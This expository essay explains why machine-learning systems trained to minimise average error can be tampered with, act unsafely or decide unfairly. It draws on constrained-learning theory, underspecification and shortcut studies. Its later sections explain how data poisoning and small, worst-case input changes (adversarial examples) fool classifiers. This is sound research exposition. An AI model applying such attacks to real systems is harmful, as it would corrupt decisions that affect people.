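# Why systems trained only on data can be tampered with, act unsafely or decide unfairly

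## How systems learn from data, and what a requirement is

Machine learning builds software from examples. Instead of writing rules that separate a stop sign from a speed-limit sign, a developer collects labelled photographs of both, and a training procedure adjusts a general-purpose program until its answers match the labels. Banks score loan applications this way, and car makers use it for steering and braking. Some of these systems have failed in ways that their test accuracy did not reveal: an attacker fools one with a barely visible change to a picture, a car hits someone, or a scoring system treats one group of people worse than another. Much of the research on such failures starts from the fact that training makes an average error small or an average reward large. Anything else that people want from the system has to be added to the procedure separately, or the trained system may lack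 it.

### Fitting a model to examples

In this field, a model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large neural network has millions or billions of them. We write $\theta$ for all the parameters together and $f_\theta(x)$ for the model's output on an input $x$. A loss is a second formula that compares the output with the correct answer $y$ and gives a single number for how bad the output was.

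A classifier for photographs of road signs outputs a probability for every kind of sign, and a common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct one. If the photograph shows a stop sign and the model gives "stop" a probability of 90 per cent, the loss is about 0.1; at 10 per cent, the loss is 2.3. The number of mistakes would be closer to what the developer cares about, but a slight change to one parameter usually changes no answers, so the count gives little indication of how to adjust the parameters. Developers therefore often minimise a more tractable substitute, a practice that *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016) attributes to computation or to the high dimension of the data.

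The developer wants a small loss on road signs in general, including those that nobody has photographed yet. Call the source of photographs and labels $\mathcal{D}$. The ideal objective is then

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{Loss}(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

In words: find the parameters that make the loss smallest on average over everything the source could produce, with likely cases counting for more than unlikely ones. This average is the expected loss. Its traditional name is "risk", as *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) explains, and nobody can compute it, because nobody knows $\mathcal{D}$. What the developer has is a sample of $N$ examples, so training uses their average instead:

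$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{Loss}(f_\theta(x_n),\,y_n)$$

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the parameters that give the smallest average loss on the $N$ training examples. Most modern machine learning uses some version of it.

The usual way to find such parameters is gradient descent. The computer works out, for each parameter, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the average loss, and how steeply. Then it moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and starts again:

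$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,(\text{average loss})$$

Here $\nabla_\theta$ is the list of slopes, one per parameter, and $\eta$ is the step size. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples to save time. With a neural network, the procedure often ends at a good value, though perhaps not the lowest possible one.

A loan model is trained by the same procedure. The input is an application (income, debts, years in the current job), the label records whether a past borrower repaid, and the loss is large when the model makes a confident forecast that turns out to be wrong.

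### Learning to act

A driving agent has to choose one action after another, and each action affects the situation it meets next. For such systems developers use reinforcement learning, in which a reward takes the place of the loss. The agent follows a policy $\pi_\theta$, a model that turns the current state $s_t$ (position, speed, what the sensors register) into an action, and after each action a formula written by the designer pays out a reward, for instance for progress towards the destination. The objective is

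$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,\mathrm{Reward}\big(s_t,\,\pi_\theta(s_t)\big)\right]$$

The goal is to find the parameters with which the agent collects the most reward over a whole trip, averaged over the trips it might make, with later reward counting for somewhat less. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99, for example, a reward a hundred steps away is worth a little over a third of the same reward now. Training again replaces the expectation with an average over a finite number of trips, often simulated ones. *Learning under requirements* (Chamon, 2024), a set of lecture slides, puts the average loss and the average reward side by side and labels the pair empirical risk minimisation. Luiz Chamon is an engineer at École polytechnique in France, and his work with Alejandro Ribeiro of the University of Pennsylvania is the main source of the proposal that developers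 should write requirements into training as constraints.

### What learning theory promises

A small loss on the training examples would be worth little if it did not carry over to new ones. How closely a quantity measured on training data matches its value on new data from the same source is its generalisation, and the classical theory of it, which Chamon credits to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971 and to Valiant in 1984, goes by the name of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. Take a class of models, say all the networks of one design, and let $P^\star$ be the lowest expected loss that any of them can reach. The class is PAC learnable if, for every tolerance $\epsilon$ and every failure probability $\delta$, some finite number of examples is enough to obtain a model $f$ with

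$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Loss}(f(x),\,y)\big] \le P^\star + \epsilon \quad \text{with probability at least } 1-\delta$$

and that number must be enough whatever the source of the data. "Approximately" refers to $\epsilon$: the model comes close to the best in its class. "Probably" refers to $\delta$, the chance that the developer happened to draw an unrepresentative sample.

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, recount the classical result that a class of models is learnable exactly when its VC dimension $d$ is finite. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of the class as the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way. When it is finite, empirical risk minimisation finds a model within the tolerance $\epsilon$, with failure probability at most $\delta$, given enough examples. The number that suffices grows in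 proportion to $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$. Halving the tolerance therefore takes four times as many examples, whereas cutting the failure probability from one in a hundred to one in a thousand takes comparatively few more.

The best model in the class may still be poor, and the guarantees hold only if the new data come from the same source as the old. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from the early months of Covid-19 in which developers used a common collection of chest scans as the control group for scans of Covid patients. The control scans came from children, so the models learned to distinguish adults from children. They would presumably have kept scoring well on new data with the same make-up. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report on learning in cars,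 aircraft and similar systems, the guarantees in general rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the expected loss. Chamon's slides summarize this as "Learning is doing exactly what we asked for." Two loan models with the same expected loss satisfy the inequality equally well, even if one of them wrongly refuses far more women than men. If the loss doesn't include collisions or doctored photographs, the theorem puts no limit on the harm from either. According to Chamon and Ribeiro, adding a term for the requirement to the objective (a penalty) gives a guarantee about the combined total, but not about whether the system meets the requirement.

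### What counts as a requirement

A requirement is a statement about a system's behaviour that must hold for the system to be acceptable, and it usually contains a threshold. For example, "the probability of a collision on a trip in this city is at most $\delta$" specifies what to measure, which cases to cover and what the limit is. Without these details, a statement such as "the car should be safe" is too vague to test.

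Chamon and Ribeiro write requirements in two mathematical forms. An average requirement limits a mean or a rate over many cases:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_i}\big[\ell_i(f(x),\,y)\big] \le c_i$$

A pointwise requirement limits the same kind of quantity in each single case, leaving out at most a set of cases with probability zero:

$$\ell_j(f(x),\,y) \le c_j \quad \text{for almost every } (x,y) \text{ from } \mathcal{D}_j$$

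The quantity $\ell$ can differ from the training loss, and the source can differ from the one that supplied the training data. The source could be photographs that an attacker has altered, or applications from women only.

Probabilities belong with the averages. Score each trip 1 if the car hits something and 0 if it does not, and the mean score is the collision rate. A car can thus satisfy "fewer than one collision in a million trips" and still collide. The difference between the two forms looks like this in the three running examples, with invented thresholds:

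| System | Average requirement | Pointwise requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Road-sign classifier | At least 90 per cent of altered photographs still get the right label | No alteration below a set size changes the label of any photograph |
| Driving agent | The probability of a collision per trip is below a set limit | The car never exceeds the speed limit |
| Loan model | Refusal rates for men and women differ by at most two percentage points | Changing only the recorded sex on an application never changes the decision |

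Many pointwise requirements are facts that nobody would dispute and that people know before they collect any data. Giunchiglia and colleagues report 243 such requirements, written in propositional logic, for one collection of annotated road videos. One rules out a traffic light that is red and green at once, and another rules out a traffic light that moves. In their medical example, a patient's risk score for developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the same patient's score for five years. Accuracy can also be a pointwise requirement. *Feasible Learning* (Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) sets a limit on the loss of every training example, whereas ordinary training only reduces the average loss. Because a finite sample cannot settle what happens in every possible case, Chamon and Ribeiro's definition of successful learning allows a pointwise requirement to fail on a small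 share of cases, which shrinks as the number of examples grows.

No dataset contains the threshold for acceptable risk. The National Academies call the level of risk that society accepts in a given setting "tolerable risk", and observe that it differs between commercial and military use of the same aircraft. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public all need to be involved in setting it. The thresholds can also be much stricter than what learning normally achieves. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, an error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent, while under safety standards for software, critical subsystems are expected to have failure rates below $10^{-9}$.

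A requirement differs from a preference in that no gain elsewhere makes up for a breach. A designer may reasonably give up some of the smooth ride that passengers like for a shorter journey, but no saving of time justifies exceeding the agreed collision rate. Chamon and Ribeiro likewise argue that a classifier that misses its fairness requirement is of no use as a fair classifier, however accurate it is. People can change a requirement, and sometimes they must because it contradicts another. Giunchiglia and colleagues expect developers to discover some of these conflicts only as the work goes on. Changing a requirement is still a decision that somebody makes, whereas a training procedure can trade some safety for speed without anyone having decided to allow it.

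### Tampering, unsafe actions and biased decisions

Chamon grouped the failures this way in his 2020 doctoral thesis, released as De Oliveira Chamon (2021), *Constrained Learning And Inference*. Its abstract describes unchecked learned systems as "susceptible to tampering (adversarial examples) and prone to prejudiced and unsafe actions". Chamon and Ribeiro open their 2020 paper with nearly the same list and cite six reports for it. Four concern bias, in advertising, image search, criminal sentencing and recruitment; the others are a federal accident report and an article on a chatbot that turned neo-Nazi. They use the list to motivate a theory and do not define its items, so sorting actual cases requires firmer definitions. The list is also incomplete. In a later keynote, *The 5 W's and H of constrained learning*, Chamon names robustness, fairness, safety and agreement with prior knowledge.

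- **Tampering** is a deliberate change by someone else to a system's inputs, training data or weights (its learned parameters) that alters its behaviour. "Someone else" means anyone other than the people responsible for the system.
- **An unsafe action** is an action that causes or risks harm beyond an agreed limit. It needs no attacker. Harm here includes injury and damage to property or the environment, and a near miss can count.
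- **A biased decision** comes from a decision rule whose outcomes or errors differ between groups in a way that a stated criterion forbids. A single refusal seldom shows it; one has to compare many.

Whether an event counts as tampering depends on its cause, whether it counts as unsafe action depends on its consequences, and whether it counts as bias depends on a comparison between groups. One event can therefore belong to more than one category, and it is best to check a hard case against each separately.

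If someone sticks tape on a stop sign so that passing cars will classify it as a speed limit sign, that person has tampered with the cars' input without touching the cars. The National Academies count changes to the physical environment among adversarial attacks. If a car then drives through the junction, it has also acted unsafely. If a bored teenager deliberately made the same marks without thinking of cars, driving through would still be unsafe, but the marks would not be tampering, because the teenager did not intend to change a system's input. The case would belong with rust and snow. The distinction matters in practice because an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage, so a system that copes with ordinary wear may still fail at once under attack.

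A car that brakes too late in fog is unsafe, even if nobody has tampered with it and nothing in it has broken, because braking late risks more harm than any regulator would accept. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with this kind of risk, in which a system works as intended but meets a situation beyond its capabilities. If the car also braked later for people in wheelchairs than for people on foot, and a stated criterion forbade the difference, the braking rule would be biased as well.

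False loan applications can tamper with a single decision or with the model itself. An applicant who overstates her income to get a loan is tampering, because she deliberately changes an input and so alters the decision. An honest mistake would not count. The best remedy for such fraud may be to ask for payslips. A ring of fraudsters might instead file thousands of invented applications in the hope that the lender will later train on them. This is poisoning, the planting of examples in the training data to change what the model learns. If the retrained model then refuses creditworthy people from one ethnic group more often than those from other groups, and the lender's own rules forbid that, its decisions are biased because of tampering. Shutting out the fraudsters will not correct those decisions unless the lender also repairs the model.

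For all of these failures, Chamon and Ribeiro list the same three ways to impose a requirement on a learned system: build it into the model, add it to the training objective, or make it a constraint the solution must satisfy.

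## Why a low average error does not ensure that requirements are met

Developers could do without all three methods if ordinary training usually produced systems that met their requirements anyway. The argument for expecting otherwise has four steps:

1. Training chooses among models by the objective alone.
2. A system therefore meets a requirement that is missing from the objective only if the training data and the model's built-in tendencies happen to favour it.
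3. Often they do not.
4. So a low average error is no evidence that the system meets the requirement.

When several models score equally well, the objective does not determine which one training produces. That depends on factors such as the random starting values of the parameters, the order of the examples and when the developer stops training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that these factors can have large effects on behaviour that the standard test does not measure. Developers set them for convenience or leave them to a random number generator, so they favour a given requirement only by luck.

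A model's design and training procedure favour some rules over others. These built-in tendencies sometimes help, but they can also do harm. A linear formula, for example, has an output that can only move in one direction as an input rises, however noisy the data. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes a harmful case, using tasks so easy that one would expect a model to learn the right rule. Linear classifiers trained by gradient descent still came to depend on features such as the background of a picture if these accompanied the label in the training data. The paper traces this to a geometric skew and a statistical skew that such a correlation causes in the data.

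### The arithmetic of averages

Suppose that a model decides 100,000 loan applications. It gets all 100 applications from one small group wrong and all the others right. That makes 100 errors in 100,000 cases, so the model is 99.9 per cent accurate. In general, if a group makes up a share $p$ of the cases,

$$\text{overall error} = p \times \text{error in the group} + (1-p) \times \text{error elsewhere}$$

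and the error in the group can therefore be as large as the overall error divided by $p$. For the group of 100, this limit is 0.1 per cent divided by 0.1 per cent, or 100 per cent, which is no limit at all. For a group of 10,000 it would be 1 per cent. A low average thus protects large groups, but not groups whose share of the cases is about as small as the error rate. Training has little reason to protect them either. If the objective counted errors, a change that corrected all 100 of these decisions and spoiled 101 others would make it worse.

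Waterbirds is a standard collection of bird pictures in which the background, water or land, usually matches the kind of bird. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that ordinary training on data of this sort gives high average accuracy, but that accuracy on Waterbirds is only 57.3 per cent for the worst-served group, defined by bird and background together. Giving more weight to the neglected pictures raised this to 80.8 per cent, or to 85.8 per cent when the developer knew which group each picture belonged to. The model could therefore have been much more accurate on this group, but training to reduce average error gave the group too little weight.

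For some requirements, however, a low error rate is some evidence that they are met. If every correct answer satisfies the requirement, every breach is also an error, so breaches cannot outnumber errors. A model that describes traffic lights wrongly in 0.1 per cent of cases cannot describe a light as both red and green more often than that. Whether this is good enough depends on the threshold, and the failure rate that safety standards set for critical software, $10^{-9}$, is a million times lower. The error rate sets no such limit when a requirement concerns altered photographs, or what would happen if one entry on a form changed, because a system can breach the requirement without making any mistakes on the test examples.

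A model with a low average error can still violate a requirement for three reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy. The best-scoring model may violate the requirement, many models may score equally well when only some of them comply, or the data may not include the situations the requirement covers.

### The best-scoring model breaks the requirement

D'Amour and colleagues describe a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, as Winkler and others reported in 2019. Doctors had marked the skin around lesions they judged to be cancerous, and the marks were visible in the training photographs. A sensible requirement would be that removing the ink never changes the diagnosis. But the doctors may have known things the photograph does not show, such as how the lesion felt or how fast it had grown. If so, the ink carries information about the correct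 label that the rest of the picture lacks, and a model must use it to reach the lowest expected loss. In a clinic, the network would help doctors judge whether a lesion is cancerous, so they would not yet have marked it.

This and the Covid models that learned to tell adults from children are examples of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer in the training data. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists shortcuts that researchers have found in many fields, including image textures, background objects, rare words in text and doctors' rules of thumb in medical records. A poorly chosen label can do similar damage, because a model that gets better at predicting it may move further from what the developer wants.

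The National Academies call reliance on such correlations a pervasive risk of statistical learning. Developers who anticipate a particular shortcut can collect data that break the correlation, for instance by photographing lesions before anyone draws on the skin. But they have few warning signs of shortcuts they do not anticipate. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared many methods for estimating a model's accuracy on data from a new source and found that they fail when the new data contain groups defined by a strong spurious correlation. The estimates did fairly well on groups without one, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

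### Many models score equally well and only some comply

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same expected loss. D'Amour and colleagues tested for this by repeating the same training many times and changing only the random seed, the number that determines the computer's "random" choices. They checked that the models did equally well on the standard test and then gave them stress tests, which measure another property that users need. If the models' results on a stress test differ, the property it measures depends on the random seed.

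For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common neural network, on the ImageNet photographs. They also adapted BiT, a larger network that Google had already trained on a much bigger collection, to ImageNet 30 times. The stress tests used ImageNet photographs with severe artificial damage and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between models in brackets.

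| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models score almost the same on the standard test, but the spread between their scores is more than twenty times as large on pixelated photographs. Models within one standard deviation of the average get between 17.3 and 22.1 per cent of these right. If the requirement were 20 per cent, whether a model passed would depend on its random seed. A developer could not have picked the better models in advance, because the standard score did not reliably predict how a model would do on the pixelated photographs.

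Still, the random seed accounts for only a small part of the failure. ResNet-50 models lose an average of 56 points on pixelated photographs, but differ from seed to seed by only a few points. Most of the loss is common to all the models and must have another cause, probably that the training data contained few such pictures. D'Amour and colleagues think their figures underestimate underspecification, since a developer makes many arbitrary choices besides the seed.

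Their language experiment tested for stereotypes. They trained five copies of BERT, a text model with 340 million parameters, on the same general text, and then made 20 models from each copy by training it further on a specific task with different random seeds. One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models got between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent of the standard test right. The stress test used sentences that mention a profession and whose wording settles whom the pronoun means, so "he" or "she" should make no difference. The researchers measured how far each model's answer shifted with the pronoun's gender, and correlated the shift with the actual share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, about as wide a range as earlier work had found between entirely different types of model, and was almost unrelated to accuracy. A model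 could therefore do well without strong stereotypes, although none of the 100 was free of them. Part of the variation came from the general training, so the strength of the stereotypes in a developer's model depends partly on chance differences in the model it was built on.

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years later. Doctors expect that, all else being equal, a more advanced stage never improves a patient's chances. A neural network and a model made of many small decision trees both broke this rule, in different ways, although they had learned from the same data. When the researchers imposed the doctors' expectations on a tree model as constraints, it performed no worse. So a model that met those expectations and performed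 just as well was possible, but ordinary training had not produced it.

The same comparison is useful in other cases. It involves training a second model with the requirement imposed and measuring how much the score drops. Chamon's slides give an example about predicting reoffending, in which limiting the differences in prediction rates between races reduced accuracy from 68 to 67 per cent. Here ordinary training did favour the non-compliant model, but only slightly.

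An easier approach is to train many models from different random seeds and keep one that complies. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined this for certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a mathematical proof guarantees that no change below a set size alters the model's answer. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, models that did well on one test set also did well on another, with a correlation of at least 96.6 per cent. On the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation fell as low as 31.1 per cent, so a developer who kept the model with the best test result might have chosen one that did well mostly by chance.

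### The data never show the situations that matter

D'Amour and colleagues give an example that is simple enough to work through by hand. In a standard model of an epidemic, $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and $D$ is the number of days for which that person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows exponentially at the rate

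$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

and case numbers from those early weeks determine only this difference. Take $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 5$, which gives $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ per day. With $\beta = 0.35$ and $D = 20$ the result is $0.35 - 0.05$, again 0.3. Both versions fit the early data equally well. But if the epidemic runs its course, about 23 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in one version and about 58 per cent in the other. A hospital that requires a usable forecast of the peak gets no help from the fit. In the researchers' own simulations, the predicted peaks lay orders of magnitude apart, and the value of $D$ at which the computer began its search determined which forecast came out.

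Neural networks can be in the same position. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes networks trained on 200,000 bracket sequences that all fit two rules. Under one rule, a sequence is acceptable if the brackets nest properly, as in "(())". The other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The sequence ")(" fits only the second rule, and the training data contained no sequences of that kind. A trained model may follow either rule on such sequences. Each network went through the training set five times, but repetition could not help distinguish the rules, since every sequence fit both.

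Requirements about danger and attack often concern situations that are rare or missing in the data. Recordings of normal driving contain few crashes, and ordinary photographs contain no adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the model get them wrong. The National Academies write that training data "specify" a learned component. The component therefore has no specification for situations that the data do not cover, and the standard test usually does not reveal this gap because its examples come from the same source as the training data.

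### Requirements that every label satisfies

A model that reproduced its training labels perfectly would meet any requirement that all the labels meet, so ordinary training should have its best chance with such requirements. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 243 logical requirements written for 22 road videos, each about eight minutes long. Boxes mark the road users and traffic lights in the videos, and each box has some of 41 possible labels for what the thing is, what it is doing and where it is. Of the requirements, 214 say that two labels cannot both apply to the same box. The researchers dropped any requirement that the labels broke even once. One was that nothing can move towards and away from the camera car at the same time, which the labels broke because the human annotators had made mistakes. The remaining requirements allow about five million of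 the roughly two trillion possible combinations of labels.

The researchers then trained six leading video models in the usual way. For each box, these models give every label a number between 0 and 1 and attach the label if its number exceeds a threshold. At all thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90 per cent of the predictions broke at least one requirement, and at 0.9 the share was 99 per cent. (Their 2023 paper gives the minimum as 89 per cent.) All six models sometimes labelled a traffic light as red and green at once. One model, RCGRU, scored higher on detection than another, C2D, but broke the requirements more often.

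These shares probably exaggerate how often the models contradicted themselves. Two of the rules require labels to be present: every box must contain some agent, and every agent except a traffic light must have a location. A box without any labels breaks both. The typical prediction broke about two rules, so many of the breaches may have been missing labels. The models were also inaccurate, scoring between 27.6 and 30.8 out of 100 on the usual measure of detection quality, with the more lenient standard for placing the boxes. ROAD-R is good evidence that a model does not learn a rule just because the rule holds throughout its data, but weaker evidence about models whose error is low. Even those models would need to be very accurate to avoid mistakes, because one that got each of the 41 labels right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would still make a mistake in about a third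 of its boxes.

Giunchiglia and colleagues (2023) also tested their diabetes requirement, which is that a patient's predicted risk must not be lower for a longer period than for a shorter one. They used participants in UK Biobank, a health study of around 500,000 people, who were aged 40 or over and had never had diabetes. They trained separate models to predict who would develop it within one year, two years and so on up to ten. Neural networks and XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, broke the requirement for over 99 per cent of patients. Logistic regression and random forests broke it for about 20 per cent. The random forests had the fewest breaches and the lowest score for the five-year forecast. Each model had a separate training objective for its own period, and nothing in the training compared one period with another. The counts include breaches of any size, and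 the researchers expect these breaches to do little direct harm.

Neither study tested a random sample of requirements, so we cannot estimate from their figures how often trained systems violate requirements in general. The figures do support the claim that training often fails to make systems meet requirements, even simple ones that the data never contradict.

### Whether more data and larger models solve the problem

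Larger models and more training data can reduce these failings. BiT, which has a larger network than ResNet-50 and far more training data, gets 55.5 per cent of pixelated photographs right, compared with 19.7 per cent for ResNet-50. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) found that the differences between random seeds shrink quickly as the training data grow, though in a tiny language model. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) gave further training to two models that handle both images and text, with 7 and 11 billion parameters. As the training data included more kinds of shortcut, both models got better at resisting kinds they had not trained on.

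But each of these results has a limit. The shrinking differences in the tiny language model were in ordinary performance, which also hardly varied between seeds in the experiments of D'Amour and colleagues. BiT's accuracy under altered contrast varied more from seed to seed than ResNet-50's, and D'Amour and colleagues concluded that underspecification remains a problem in scaled-up models. The two models in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* got worse at ordinary pictures as they got better at misleading ones.

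More data can also appear to help when it doesn't. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a research competition entry in which the error score fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew from 2,000 to 3,000 examples. When the researchers repeated the training with three new seeds, the average score differed by no more than one test item between training set sizes, and all nine new runs failed on the same 18 items. Two runs with identical scores disagreed on 17 items. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compared language models with 57 million and 760 million parameters and found that the choice of training data generally affected both in similar ways. That suggests that making a model larger does not remove the influence of its training data, but even 760 million parameters is small by current standards. None of these studies repeated the full training of the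 largest models fifty times, which would be very expensive.

Scale helps most when many models score almost equally well. Exact ties are probably rare, and if the compliant model is slightly better, more data help training detect the difference. Correct decisions for the group of 100 in 100,000 would improve the average by only 0.001. To detect a difference $\epsilon$ of that size, the classical bound, which grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, requires a million examples multiplied by a term for the flexibility of the class of models. This is a worst-case figure, and fewer examples may be enough in practice. But if a compliant and a non-compliant model have the same expected loss, more data from the same source will not help training select the compliant one.

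When the best-scoring model breaks the requirement, the developer needs different data or a different objective. More data from the same source would, if anything, make the problem worse, because training would come closer to producing that model. Making the skin network larger may only help it detect fainter traces of ink.

If the relevant situations are missing from the data, a larger collection helps only if it is also more varied, as larger collections from the internet often are. For example, case numbers from the early weeks of a thousand identical epidemics would still determine only $\beta - 1/D$, while data from a single complete epidemic would help to separate $\beta$ from $D$. Rare situations that are in the data have little effect on the average error, as with the small group of loan applicants, and an attacker can look for situations that are still missing.

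## Tampering with inputs, training data and weights

Attackers can search for such gaps by changing the inputs of a finished system. They can also create new gaps by planting examples in the training data or altering the weights after training. These attacks don't necessarily lower the system's score on its standard test.

### Small changes to an input

D'Amour and colleagues damaged their photographs without regard to the model they were testing. An attacker chooses the change to suit the model, so researchers who study attacks look for the worst change possible within an agreed limit. Usually the limit is that no colour value in the picture may move by more than a small distance $\epsilon$, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). In the learning theory above, $\epsilon$ stood for a tolerance; here it is the size of the change. The quantity of interest is then

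$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{Loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $\delta$ is the list of changes, one for each colour value, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest of them. The part in brackets is the worst-case loss for a single picture, and the expectation averages it over all pictures. A model's robust accuracy is the share of pictures that it still gets right after the worst allowed change.

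A simple model shows why tiny changes can matter. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. Suppose the model multiplies each input by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A positive total means "stop sign" and a negative total means "speed-limit sign". Let $\epsilon$ be 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

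If each input moves up or down by 0.01 with equal probability, it shifts the total by 0.0001 in one direction or the other. Most of these shifts cancel out, so the total typically changes by $\sqrt{3072}\times 0.0001$, or about 0.006. If an attacker instead moves every input in the direction that raises the total, it rises by $3072\times 0.0001$, or about 0.31. The chosen change is therefore about 55 times as effective as random noise of the same size, and nobody looking at the picture would notice either one. It would raise a total of −0.2 above zero, while the noise would leave it negative.

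*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing each input by a chosen $\epsilon$ shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$, whereas noise shifts it by an amount that grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. An attacker can therefore shift the total further in a high-resolution picture, which has more inputs. In a test on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, such changes raised the error rate from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent. The changes were large, at up to 0.25 per pixel, but the digits were almost pure black and white and people could still read them.

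A neural network did little better, getting 89.4 per cent of the altered digits wrong with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Training on digits with random noise hardly helped. In two versions of this experiment, the networks still got 86.2 and 90.4 per cent of the attacked digits wrong. A developer who has tested a model on noisy pictures therefore knows very little about how it will do under attack.

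### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers still disagree about why neural networks have this weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that many small changes add up in a network much as they do in the linear model, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this idea. Many networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions within which the output is exactly linear. If near-linearity were the cause, a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. They did not, and the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. That may be too strong, because small effects can also add up across several regions if the slopes are similar. Near-linearity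 explains how small changes add up, but not why a network gives weight to thousands of barely visible details.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, have an answer to that question: the details help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function $g$ that turns a picture into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

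$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,g(x)\big]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A feature that meets only the first condition is predictive but fragile. Ordinary training does not require the second condition, so models use fragile features along with robust ones such as ears and tails.

The evidence comes from an experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of things. The researchers altered each training photograph very slightly, so that an existing network would mistake, say, a dog for a cat. Then they labelled the photograph "cat". To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout. They trained a new network on it and tested the network on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3 per cent right, compared with 95.3 per cent after training on the original data and 10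 per cent for guessing.

Some of this success could have come from visible features, which the alterations might also have changed slightly. A second version of the experiment therefore based the wrong label on the true one, so that every dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible features would then call dogs cats in the test too, and do worse than guessing. The new network still got 43.7 per cent right, so it must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also holds for unaltered photographs. This means that at least some adversarial changes carry real information about the label and are not just accidents of one network.

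The researchers also modified the photographs to keep mainly the features that a robust network relied on. Ordinary training on these photographs produced a fairly robust network, so robustness depends on the data as well as the training method.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied how many examples a classifier needs to resist attack. In their artificial problem, the two classes are overlapping, bell-shaped clouds of points with $d$ coordinates. A single example can be enough to learn a classifier with an error rate of 1 per cent. To keep that error rate when an attacker can change the inputs by a fixed amount, the number of examples must grow roughly with $\sqrt{d}$, and they proved that no learning method can avoid this growth. For 3,072 coordinates, the square root is again about 55.

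Something similar happened on CIFAR-10. A network trained to resist attacks classified nearly all the altered training photographs correctly, but only 47 per cent of the altered test photographs. Its robustness generalised poorly, even though its ordinary accuracy carried over quite well, at about 87 per cent on unaltered test photographs.

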